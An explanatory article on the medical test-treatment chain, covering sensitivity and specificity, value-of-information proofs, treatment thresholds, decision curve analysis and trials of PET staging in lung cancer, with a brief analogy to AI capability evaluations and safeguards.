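# The test-treatment chain: why accurate detection needs an effective response

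## What is the test-treatment chain?

The test-treatment chain is the sequence of events that links a medical test to a patient's health. Someone carries out the test, and a clinician reads the result, makes a diagnosis and chooses a treatment. The patient receives the treatment, and their health improves, worsens or stays the same. Researchers who study diagnostic tests use the idea to argue that a scan or blood test rarely makes anyone healthier by itself. Most of its effect comes from what people do with the result, so even a very accurate test gives little or no benefit if nobody acts on it or the response does not work.

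For example, British researchers tested whether finding ovarian cancer earlier would save lives, because the advanced disease has a poor prognosis. They randomly assigned more than 200,000 women to a combined programme built around repeated blood tests for the protein CA-125, to ultrasound screening, or to no screening. *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility* (Faviou, Economidou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the long-term results. The combined programme raised the number of cancers found at stage I or II by 39.2% compared with no screening, but after a median of 16.3 years there was no significant reduction in deaths from ovarian and tubal cancer. The treatment that followed earlier diagnosis did not measurably lower the number of women who died.

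### Accuracy

Accuracy is how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who do not, and it takes two numbers to express. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors test 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

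| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Test negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Reading down the columns gives a sensitivity of 90 out of 100, or 90%, and a specificity of 855 out of 900, or 95%. Prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the condition, is 10%. A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance that the result is right. Reading along the row gives this positive predictive value, which is 90 out of 135, or about 67%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a negative result is right, is 855 out of 865, or about 99%.

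Predictive values shift with prevalence even when the test stays exactly the same:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 10,000 people take the same test and 100 of them are ill, prevalence falls to 1%. The test still finds 90 of the 100, but it now also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495 false alarms, and the positive predictive value drops to about 15%. Screening programmes face similarly low prevalence, because most of the people they test are well. Faviou and colleagues note that in an American trial comparing annual ovarian screening with usual care in 78,216 women, surgeons operated on 1,080 women who turned out not to have ovarian cancer, and 163 of them suffered at least one serious complication.

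The two separate numbers matter because the proportion of all results that are correct can be high even for a test that detects no cases. That proportion is 94.5% here, but a test that declared everybody healthy would score 90% in the first group and 99% in the second.

Filling in such a table also requires a trusted way to find out who is really ill, known as a reference standard or "gold standard". *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, a chapter in a US National Academies report, gives the example of checking the stress electrocardiogram against coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Estimates can still be badly wrong if investigators study the wrong patients. Early studies put the specificity of one heart scan, radionuclide ventriculography, at 93%, but a later one put it at 49%. At 49%, the scan would wrongly flag about half of the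 people without coronary disease, and many of them may have had an angiogram they did not need.

None of these figures depends on whether a treatment exists. Sensitivity in the table above would be 90% whether the disease were curable with a week of tablets or untreatable.

### Five steps from test to treatment

Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a large set of published trials that randomised patients to different tests and followed them through treatment. They describe five steps from test to treatment. A clinician administers a test, considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to decide on a diagnosis, chooses a treatment, and carries it out.

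Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues give the example of a bladder cancer trial in which every step worked. Doctors look for this cancer with a cystoscope, a thin camera that they pass into the bladder. Fluorescent light reveals lesions that ordinary white light misses, so doctors in the trial identified substantially more lesions at the first diagnosis and treated them immediately. The cancer came back significantly less often in patients examined this way. Diagnostic yield refers to the people who get an appropriate diagnosis, therapeutic yield to those who get appropriate treatment, and treatment efficacy to how much that treatment improves their outcomes. Better accuracy helped these patients because it raised both yields and because removing the extra lesions was effective.

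Features of a test other than its accuracy can alter a step in the chain. Some patients cannot take a given test, and some tests give unclear results. In a trial of patients with acute chest pain, doctors sent significantly more patients to angiography after an exercise electrocardiogram than after a stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart under exertion), because the electrocardiogram more often left the diagnosis uncertain. Speed matters too. Among patients who had caught pneumonia on a ventilator, a rapid test of which antibiotics would work gave definitive results an average of 2.8 days earlier than the standard test, and patients given the rapid test had fewer days of fever and fewer days on the ventilator.

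For this reason, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues compare whole strategies, meaning a test and everything that follows from it. As an example, they consider replacing conventional imaging with a single PET-CT scan in women who may have a recurrence of breast cancer. PET-CT is more accurate, so more women should get the right diagnosis and treatment. A single scan might also save time, unless that time is lost waiting for a specialist to read it. Women who cannot have PET-CT would go back to the old series of scans. Doctors might at first hesitate to base a decision on one result instead of several. An accuracy study alone would cover only the first of these effects.

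### Six levels of evidence

The five steps have an older counterpart. Fryback and Thornbury, who had worked together at the University of Michigan, proposed a ladder of six levels for judging research on medical scans in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). Each level corresponds to a kind of study, and most of them line up with a step in the chain:

| Level | What a study at this level examines | Nearest step in the chain |
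|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the machine produces good images | Test |
| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity of the readings | Result |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the referring doctor's view of the diagnosis changes | Diagnosis |
| 4. Management | Whether the plan for the patient changes | Choice of treatment |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients fare better | What follows the treatment |
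| 6. Cost to society | Costs and benefits to society as a whole | Beyond the chain |

The levels match the steps, except that no level between the plan and the outcome covers whether the patient received the treatment. If nobody carried out the plan, the only sign would be a disappointing result at level 5, and an investigator would need the finer steps to find out why.

Fryback and Thornbury hold that success at each level is necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the levels above it. (Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues dispute the "necessary" half, since a test can help patients without being more accurate than its rival.) *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes two tests that succeeded only at the lower levels. Randomised trials of emergency endoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera into the gut of patients with internal bleeding, found that it added diagnostic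 information but did not change the rate of surgery, the length of hospital stay, or the number of deaths. In the late 1980s, magnetic resonance imaging showed the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis better than any other method, but no effective therapy existed, so the extent of the lesions did not affect treatment decisions. Drugs that slow the disease have since given doctors a use for the same images, even without better scanners.

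The idea goes back to the arrival of computed tomography (CT) in the early 1970s, when hospitals were buying very expensive scanners with little evidence that they benefited patients. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) traces the history. The American College of Radiology set up a committee on efficacy under Lee Lusted, a radiologist, which distinguished three things an X-ray examination might change: the probability of a diagnosis, the plan of therapy, and whether the patient ended up better off. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who studied the new scanners, wrote that part of the difficulty with a diagnostic test was its "remoteness from health outcome". For a 1977 study of CT head scans, he and his colleagues interviewed the doctors of 194 patients before and after the scan, and found that treatment plans changed for 19% of the patients.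 This finding concerns management, level 4 on the later ladder, and doesn't show whether those patients did better as a result.

Who thought of the levels first was a sensitive question. In a 1978 letter to *JAMA*, *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination*, a correspondent pointed out that Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback had developed and piloted the hierarchy at Michigan between 1971 and 1973, as part of the College's own study. They asked doctors for a diagnosis, and how sure they were of it, before and after an X-ray of the urinary tract, and converted the change in certainty into a log likelihood ratio. For instance, if a doctor moved from 20% to 80% sure, the odds would have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold change, or about 1.2 in base-10 logarithms. The team had also hoped to measure the effect on treatment, but according to Lijmer and colleagues this failed because doctors balked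 at writing a treatment plan for a patient with, say, blood in the urine who had not yet had the X-ray.

Lijmer and colleagues counted 19 such schemes published between 1978 and 2007, most of them derived from the radiologists' levels. They think the levels are useful for distinguishing kinds of study but doubt that research has to go through them in order, because evaluation in practice tends to return to earlier steps. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 article on tests for infectious disease, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services use the levels, among other frameworks, to decide what to pay for, but the trials that manufacturers run before launch mostly provide evidence at levels 1 and 2. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, finds that radiology research still rarely goes beyond the two lowest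 levels.

### Clinical utility and two kinds of marker

A test's success in improving patients' outcomes is usually called clinical utility. Strictly, it means the net improvement in outcomes from using a test, compared with not using it or with using another. The glossary in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) has a looser definition, which also counts a test that provides "useful information" about a disease or its treatment. Endoscopy for internal bleeding might well meet the looser definition, but it does not meet the strict one, which the argument about the chain depends on.

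The word "net" means that harms count too, such as the needless operations in the American ovarian trial. Utility also depends on how a test is used. Procalcitonin, for example, is a substance in the blood that rises in bacterial infection. Faviou and colleagues report that intensive-care doctors who use it to decide when to stop antibiotics shorten treatment by about two days. Strategies that used the same measurement to step up antibiotics brought no such benefit and could add to the burden of treatment. A claim about the clinical utility of procalcitonin therefore needs to specify the decision it informs.

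Tests that forecast how patients will do can measure prognostic or predictive markers. A prognostic marker shows who is likely to do badly. For example, patients with heart failure tend to fare worse if they have high blood levels of the peptide NT-proBNP. A predictive marker shows who is likely to benefit from a particular treatment. Breast tumours with oestrogen receptors respond to the drug tamoxifen, while those without them respond little or not at all.

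Prognostic and predictive markers are easy to confuse because both sort patients into groups with different outcomes. A prognostic marker might divide patients into those with a 40% risk of death and those with a 10% risk, for a disease that no drug affects. It would be an excellent prognostic marker, but it would give a doctor no reason to treat anyone differently. With a predictive marker, the risk might be 30% in both groups without treatment, while a drug cuts it to 15% in one group and leaves it at 30% in the other. This marker can't be used to tell which untreated patients are at higher risk, but it identifies who should get the drug. A researcher can show that a marker is prognostic by measuring it and following patients over time. To show that it is predictive, the researcher has to compare treated with untreated patients in both groups, because the claim is about the difference that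 treatment makes.

AI developers also run tests. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as skill at attacking computer systems. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold a model back. These protections, or safeguards, include training a model to refuse certain requests, software that detects misuse, monitoring, restricted access and delayed release. In the test-treatment chain, they take the place that treatment has in medicine.

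## Why is a test worth nothing if no result leads to an effective response?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines a test's value as the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information. If a test is free and the chooser always responds to results in the best way, its value cannot be negative, because the chooser can ignore the result. If the same action would be best whatever the result, the test's value is zero.

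Several people reached this conclusion independently. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), used the idea to work out what a sample of data is worth. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard applied it to a company bidding for a contract. The value of knowing its rivals' lowest bid is the extra profit the company can expect to make with that knowledge. The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page general proof in 1967.

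Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle that Good wanted to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor can work out Eclipse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, or from that fact and many others. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the figure based on more evidence, when both may be correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that a better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well, and often better. Torsell finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched one in the 1920s but never published it.

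### Why a free test cannot hurt an ideal chooser

In a hypothetical screening programme, doctors test 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2%) have a disease that kills 30% of untreated patients. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 180 of the ill people and 490 of the healthy ones. Treatment cuts an ill person's risk of death by a quarter, from 30% to 22.5%, but it kills 0.5% of everyone who takes it, ill or healthy.

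If doctors treated all 670 people with positive results, they would prevent 13.5 deaths from the disease (7.5% of 180) and cause 3.35 (0.5% of 670). If they treated the 9,330 people with negative results, they would prevent 1.5 deaths among the 20 missed cases and cause 46.65. The net figures are:

| Group | Net deaths averted by treating | Net deaths averted by not treating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
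| Positive result (670) | 10.15 | 0 | Treat |
| Negative result (9,330) | −45.15 | 0 | Do not treat |
| Everyone, with no test (10,000) | −35 | 0 | Do not treat |

Without the test, the doctors cannot tell these people apart, so they must make one choice for all of them. The better choice is to treat nobody, which averts no deaths. With the test, they can choose separately for each row, and they avert 10.15 deaths. The value of the test is the difference, 10.15 deaths averted.

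The general proof works the same way. Let *s* stand for the patient's true state, *r* for a result and *a* for an action. P(*s*) is the probability of the state before the test, P(*r* | *s*) is the probability of the result given the state, and U(*a*, *s*) is how good the outcome is. The contribution of one result, when it leads to one action, is:

g(*r*, *a*) = sum over *s* of P(*s*) × P(*r* | *s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

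The expected utilities are then:

without the test = maximum over *a* of [sum over *r* of g(*r*, *a*)]

with the test = sum over *r* of [maximum over *a* of g(*r*, *a*)]

The two calculations differ only in whether we choose an action for each result and then add up across results, or add up first and then choose one action. Someone who picks the best action for each result can still pick the same action every time, so they do at least as well as someone who must pick one action for everybody. They do equally well only if a single action is best for every result.

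Sensitivity and specificity enter this calculation through P(*r* | *s*). A more accurate test makes the probability of illness differ more between people with positive and negative results, but that has no value if the same action is best for both. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 article on choosing laboratory tests, requires a test to meet an "action-changing condition", meaning that at least one possible result must lead to a different action from the one the clinician would otherwise have taken. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, quote an example from outside medicine by the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and wonders who will win the next presidential election. He realises that he would buy it whether a Republican or a Democrat won, so he has no reason to wait for the election.

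The proof depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test has to be free, and it must not alter the thing it measures. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to prove that it is dry. Choosers also have to be sure that they will respond rationally. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who understands the result perfectly and then picks the worst available action. A free and accurate test could harm this person.

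Bradley and Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem also fails to carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as a doctor who can say only that the chance of disease is between 1% and 5%. These objections all apply to the claim that free information never hurts. The claim that a test is worth nothing if it changes nobody's action needs much less support, because people who do the same thing whatever the result get the same outcomes, apart from any effect of the test itself and any value they place on knowing.

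### Writing the chain as a formula

The ideal chooser treats everyone who should have treatment, but real programmes lose people along the way. A practical version of the calculation therefore needs a term for the share of positive results that someone acts on:

net deaths averted = (true positives × share acted on × deaths averted per case treated) − (people treated × deaths caused per person treated) − (people tested × deaths caused per test)

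Suppose that 80% of the people with positive results in the invented programme receive the treatment, and that the test itself is harmless. Doctors treat 144 ill people and 392 healthy ones. They avert 144 × 0.075 = 10.8 deaths and cause 536 × 0.005 = 2.7, for a net gain of about 8.1. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Version of the programme | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Deaths averted | Deaths caused | Net deaths averted |
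|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 144 | 392 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Perfect test | 160 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Treatment twice as good | 144 | 392 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
| Useless treatment | 144 | 392 | 0 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Making the test perfect averts about 3 more deaths, while doubling the effect of the treatment averts almost 11 more. If the treatment does not work, the programme causes between two and three deaths and prevents none, even though the test is as accurate as before. Even with a perfect test, doctors would treat 160 ill people without benefit, and on average 0.8 of them would die from the treatment.

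This happens because the first term is a product, which is zero if nobody acts on the results or the treatment does nothing, however many cases the test finds. The harm to people who receive the treatment remains, because it doesn't depend on whether the treatment works.

The best link to improve is often the weakest one, so better treatment does not always matter more than better tests. The test in the example already finds 90% of cases, so a perfect one can find only a few more. If it found just 30%, the programme would avert a net 1.4 deaths. A treatment twice as good would raise this to 5.0, but a perfect test would raise it to 11.2.

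The formula can also show where an improvement in accuracy helps. Vach, Reiser and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Diagnostic Studies*, derive the benefit of replacing one test with another:

benefit per person tested = (change in sensitivity × prevalence × gain from each newly found case) + (change in specificity × (1 − prevalence) × gain from each false alarm avoided)

In the example, treating an ill person lowers their risk of death by a net 7 percentage points (a 7.5-point benefit minus a 0.5-point risk of dying from the treatment), and not treating a healthy person avoids that 0.5-point risk. The perfect test raises sensitivity by 10 points and specificity by 5. With 80% of positives treated, detecting 20 more cases averts 1.1 deaths and avoiding 490 false alarms averts 2.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from healthy people who no longer receive a dangerous treatment.

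All of this assumes that the treatment works as well for the newly found cases as for the others. Vach and colleagues show how this can fail with a hypothetical lung cancer scan that finds every case, including those a CT scan would miss, with no additional false alarms. If the extra patients are all in the final stage of the disease, when no treatment can cure them, the scan will not lengthen anyone's life. Even if many are at an early stage, they may have a kind of tumour that resists the usual treatment. The estimate of deaths averted per case treated should therefore apply to the extra patients, and a trial in patients found by existing tests may not provide it.

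The last term, harm from the test itself, is often small, but it can be decisive in screening because everyone takes the test and few are ill. If the test in the example killed one person in every 1,000, it would cause ten deaths among the 10,000 people tested, more than the 8.1 deaths the programme prevents.

### The treatment threshold

How likely does an illness need to be before treatment is worth the risk? The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer answered this in the 1970s with a simple piece of algebra. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain from treating is *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H. This is zero when:

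*p* = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

This probability is the treatment threshold, above which treating does more good than harm. In the example, B is 7 percentage points and H is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / (7 + 0.5), or 6.7%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses the threshold in quantities that trials report, as the harm of treatment divided by the product of the relative reduction in risk and the untreated risk. In the example this is 0.5% / (25% × 30%), which is also 6.7%.

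Before the test, each person in the programme has a 2% chance of being ill, which is below the threshold. A positive result raises that chance to 180 out of 670, or 26.9%, and a negative one lowers it to 20 out of 9,330, or about 0.2%. A positive result puts the patient above the threshold, so the test has value.

If the treatment cut deaths by only 5% instead of a quarter, and nothing else changed, the threshold for treating would become 0.5% / (5% × 30%), or 33%. A positive result would still mean a 26.9% chance of illness, which is below that threshold. The best decision would be to treat nobody, whatever the result, so the same test would have no value. The treatment would still help people who are certainly ill, but not enough to justify treating people whose chance of illness is about one in four. In this programme, the test has value only if the treatment cuts deaths by more than about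 6.2%.

A test can also lose its value if the treatment is very safe. If the original treatment killed only one person in 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.13%. Even people with negative results, who have a 0.2% chance of being ill, would be above it, so the best policy would be to treat all 10,000 people without testing them.

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended the method to the decision whether to test, which added two more probabilities. Below the "testing" threshold, doctors should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, they should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. For the invented test and the original treatment, that range is about 0.4% to 40%. Below 0.4%, even a positive result leaves the chance of illness under 6.7%, and above 40%, even a negative result leaves it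 over 6.7%. With the weaker treatment, the range is about 2.7% to 83%, and the programme's 2% falls just outside it. The same test and weak treatment could do some good in a group where 5% of people were ill. A risky test would narrow the range from both ends.

Treating a test as a simple yes or no can make it look less useful than it is. Many tests give a number, and doctors choose the cutoff for a positive result. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard thresholds leave out this choice and so lead doctors to test too little. In the example with the weaker treatment, suppose a stricter cutoff lowered sensitivity to 60% but raised specificity to 99%. The test would then flag 120 ill people and 98 healthy ones, so a positive result would mean a 55% chance of illness, well above the 33% threshold. Treating everyone with a positive result would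 avert about 0.7 deaths per 10,000 people tested, which is a tiny gain but more than zero.

The threshold also depends on what the patient cares about, so Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how bad the patient considers the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. With the original treatment, a patient who thought a death caused by treatment was more than about four times as bad as a death from the disease would have a threshold above 26.9%. This patient would refuse treatment even after a positive result, so has no use for the test. Doctors' thresholds vary too. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a review, notes that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient. It adds that researchers disagree about the best way to measure the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues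 report that doctors have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice.

### Net benefit

Often the doctor already knows what disease the patient has, and wants to know how likely it is to cause a stroke, a relapse or a death. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold then applies to the risk of the outcome. If everyone in the example had the disease but their risks of death differed, it would be worth treating those whose untreated risk exceeded 0.5% / 25%, or 2%. Doctors estimate such risks with statistical models that combine age, symptoms and test results. Researchers usually judge these models by how well they rank patients by risk or how closely their predictions match what happens.

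Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin wanted a measure that also took account of what doctors do with the predictions. They introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) and called it net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold probability. A threshold of 6.7% corresponds to odds of 1 to 14, which means that the benefit of treating one ill person equals the harm of treating 14 healthy people. The invented test has a net benefit of 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.98 / 14, or 0.0145. Per 10,000 people, that is as good as finding 145 ill people with no false alarms. Treatment raises each ill person's chance of survival by 7 percentage points, so it averts 10.15 deaths in total, the same figure as in the first table.

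A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with the alternatives of treating everybody and treating nobody. For the invented test, per 10,000 people:

| Threshold | Treat those who test positive | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 180 | 190 | 0 |
| 1% | 175 | 101 | 0 |
| 6.7% | 145 | −500 | 0 |
| 20% | 58 | −2,250 | 0 |
| 33% | −65 | −4,700 | 0 |

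At a threshold of 0.1%, treating everybody is best, and at 33%, treating nobody is best. The test is useful only at thresholds in between, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row.

The article *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One model was better at ranking men by risk. Its area under the curve, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a man with cancer than to a man without it, was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the other. However, some of its predicted risks were inaccurate, and a man whose true risk is 5% may have an unnecessary biopsy if the model gives him 15%. A doctor can't tell which model to use from either fact alone. Calculating the net benefit at a sensible threshold puts errors in ranking and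 errors in predicted risk on the same scale.

Researchers like net benefit partly because they can calculate it from the data they already have for testing a model, without information about treatment. But the threshold stands in for the treatment's benefits and harms, so net benefit is accurate only if the beliefs behind the threshold are. Doctors who believed that the treatment in the example cut deaths by a quarter would choose a threshold of 6.7% and calculate a net benefit of 145. If it really cut deaths by 5%, the correct threshold would be 33%, and the same policy would have a net benefit of −65. The data on the model's predictions would not reveal the mistake.

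### When people act on results they should ignore

An ideal chooser with the weaker treatment would not treat a patient who tested positive, because 26.9% is less than 33%. Real doctors might well do so. If they treated 80% of the people with positive results, they would avert 2.2 deaths and cause 2.7 for every 10,000 people tested, a net loss of about one life per 20,000. A test that is worthless to an ideal chooser can therefore be harmful in practice, even if it is free, safe and accurate.

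Bastardi and Shafir found evidence that people do behave like this, in experiments with students at Princeton and Stanford. In one, students played a loan officer who had found that a mortgage applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, and 71% rejected the application. Other students read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and that they could find out which the next day. Three quarters chose to wait. They then learned that it was $5,000, so they had the same information as the first group, but only 44% of the students in this version rejected the application. Most people would have rejected the applicant in either case (92% did when the debt was $25,000), so waiting should have made no difference. Bastardi and Shafir think people give more weight to information they have sought and compare it with what they might have learned, so a debt of $5,000 seems like good news to someone who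 has been wondering whether it is $25,000.

Clinicians show the same pattern. *The beguiling pursuit of more information* (2001) surveyed 1,206 dialysis nurses, urologists and academic physicians about hypothetical cases. Among the nurses, 65% were willing to donate a kidney if they first chose to have a compatibility test and then learned that they were suitable, compared with 44% if they knew from the start. There were similar differences in the urologists' decisions about surgery for prostate cancer and the physicians' decisions about acute chest pain. The survey doesn't show how often patients get the wrong treatment for this reason, but it suggests that a doctor who orders a test out of curiosity, without expecting to act on it, may find it hard to ignore the result.

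People may also respond too strongly to a reassuring result. Vach and colleagues compare two patients whom a doctor wrongly clears, one after a crude symptom checklist and the other after an impressive new scan. The first may have doubts, watch for symptoms and soon see another doctor. The second may trust the scan and ignore the warning signs, so a false negative from the better test may do more damage.

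### When the useful response is to withhold treatment

A test can also help by finding people who don't need treatment, if doctors would otherwise treat everybody. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) therefore gives two formulas for the value of a test, depending on whether the patient's probability of disease before the test is below or above the treatment threshold. Below it, the value is the benefit to ill people who now receive treatment, minus the harm to healthy people with false alarms. Above it, the value is the benefit to healthy people who now avoid treatment, minus the harm to ill people whom the test misses.

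Suppose doctors use the invented test and the original treatment in a group of 10,000 people, 20% of whom are ill. That is above the 6.7% threshold, so without a test, the doctors should treat everyone. With the test, 7,600 healthy people get negative results and avoid the treatment, which prevents 38 deaths. The test also misses 200 ill people, and treating them would have prevented a net 14 deaths. The test therefore saves 24 lives, even though it doesn't lead doctors to treat anyone they would otherwise have left untreated. Measuring procalcitonin helps in intensive care in the same way, by letting doctors stop antibiotics sooner.

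A test that helps doctors decide when to withhold a treatment is valuable when some patients need the treatment and others do not. If the treatment worked for nobody, the best policy would be to stop giving it altogether, and no test would be necessary.

Vach and colleagues compare two scans for distant tumours, PET and a detailed form of CT, using a study of 160 patients with throat cancer. If the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, surgery to cure it is usually futile, and doctors offer care to relieve symptoms instead. PET found distant tumours in 20 of the 26 patients who had them, while CT found them in 13. PET also wrongly reported them in 8 of the other 134 patients, and CT did so in 3. Acting on PET instead of CT would therefore spare seven more patients a futile operation, but could deny five more a chance of cure. If sparing someone a futile operation is worth less than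 about 70% as much as giving someone that chance, switching to PET does more harm than good on these figures, even though its sensitivity is significantly higher.

A test result can guide decisions other than whether to treat. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, prefers the broader term "decision threshold" because it covers decisions such as referring a patient to a better-equipped hospital or telling someone that they have an untreatable disease. Referral easily fits the formula, because its value lies in what the hospital then does.

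## Where does the chain break in practice?

Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues want trials of tests to record what happens between the test result and the patient's outcome, such as which further tests doctors order and which treatments patients receive. Several trials have recorded enough of these steps to show roughly where the chain broke.

### Doctors do not act on the result

Surgery can cure lung cancer that has not spread far. The surgeon usually has to open the chest (a thoracotomy), and patients whose cancer has already reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest may gain little or nothing from it. Positron emission tomography (PET), which shows tissue that takes up sugar unusually fast, can reveal spread that other scans miss. In the early 2000s, teams in Australia and the Netherlands tested whether adding PET would spare patients these operations, and they got different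 results.

*Randomized controlled trial of the role of positron emission tomography* (2004) describes the Australian trial, which recruited 184 patients whom conventional staging had placed in stage I or II. The investigators expected PET to lower the proportion who had a thoracotomy by at least 10%. Of the 91 eligible patients assigned to PET, the scan moved 22 to a more advanced stage, confirmed the stage of 61 and suggested that two had no cancer. But the number of thoracotomies avoided did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.2). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. With about 90 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest reduction.

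PET led to further investigation or a change in management for 13% of patients, and gave information that could have affected management for another 13%, so doctors acted on the scan in about half the cases where it might have mattered. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues explain that the surgeons still preferred to confirm PET findings with standard operative staging, and strongly preferred to operate on all patients with stage IIIA disease. They blame the result on an "ill conceived treatment strategy" rather than on the scan.

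The Dutch trial, PLUS, enrolled 188 patients from nine hospitals who had suspected lung cancer and were due for surgery after the usual tests. Van Tinteren, Hoekstra and colleagues (2002), in *Effectiveness of positron emission tomography in the preoperative assessment of patients*, counted a thoracotomy as futile if the patient had benign disease, the surgeon opened the chest only to explore it, the cancer turned out to be stage IIIA-N2 or IIIB, or the patient relapsed or died within a year of joining the trial. In the conventional group, 41% of patients had a futile thoracotomy, compared with 21% of those who also had PET. The relative reduction was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 32% to 80%.

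A later Danish trial tested a scanner that combines PET with CT, and *Preoperative staging of lung cancer with combined PET-CT* (2009) gives its results. In both trials, the operations that PET prevented were almost entirely futile ones:

| Trial and group | Thoracotomies | Futile | Not futile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, conventional tests | 78 | 39 | 39 |
| Dutch, PET added | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Danish, conventional staging | 73 | 38 | 35 |
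| Danish, PET-CT | 60 | 21 | 39 |

Part of the disagreement between the Dutch and Australian trials comes from what the doctors believed about treatment. The Dutch trial counted an operation on stage IIIA-N2 cancer as a failure, while the Australian surgeons wanted to operate on stage IIIA patients. A scan that revealed this kind of spread was therefore a reason to cancel surgery in one trial but not in the other. The Australian surgeons' reluctance to cancel may have been reasonable, since cancelling an operation because of a false alarm would deny the patient a chance of cure.

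The patients also differed. In the Australian trial, 92% had stage I disease and PET detected stage IV disease in only two people, so there were fewer futile operations to prevent. The trial's outcome measure also included all thoracotomies, not just futile ones. Surgeons ignoring the scan is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The Danish patients lived about as long whichever scan they had, but fewer of those who had PET-CT underwent futile chest surgery. An investigator who looked only at survival would have missed this benefit.

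Doctors can also distrust a test because it is new or because it answers only part of their question. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in patients with lower airway infections. Laboratories normally examine nose and throat swabs to find out whether a virus or a bacterium is responsible. The investigators added a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which detects a microbe's genetic material and gives a faster result. Patients were not treated any sooner, because their doctors would not rely on PCR alone and waited for the slower bacterial results. This made some sense, since a patient can have both kinds of infection at once. The rapid test for pneumonia in patients on ventilators did better, perhaps because it showed directly which antibiotics would work.

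### Doctors act on the result, but the response does not help

When breast cancer has spread, some tumour cells circulate in the blood. Women with five or more of these cells in 7.5 millilitres of blood tend to die sooner. A count that stays high after the first round of chemotherapy might mean the drug isn't working, and a doctor who noticed this early could switch drugs without waiting for the tumours to grow.

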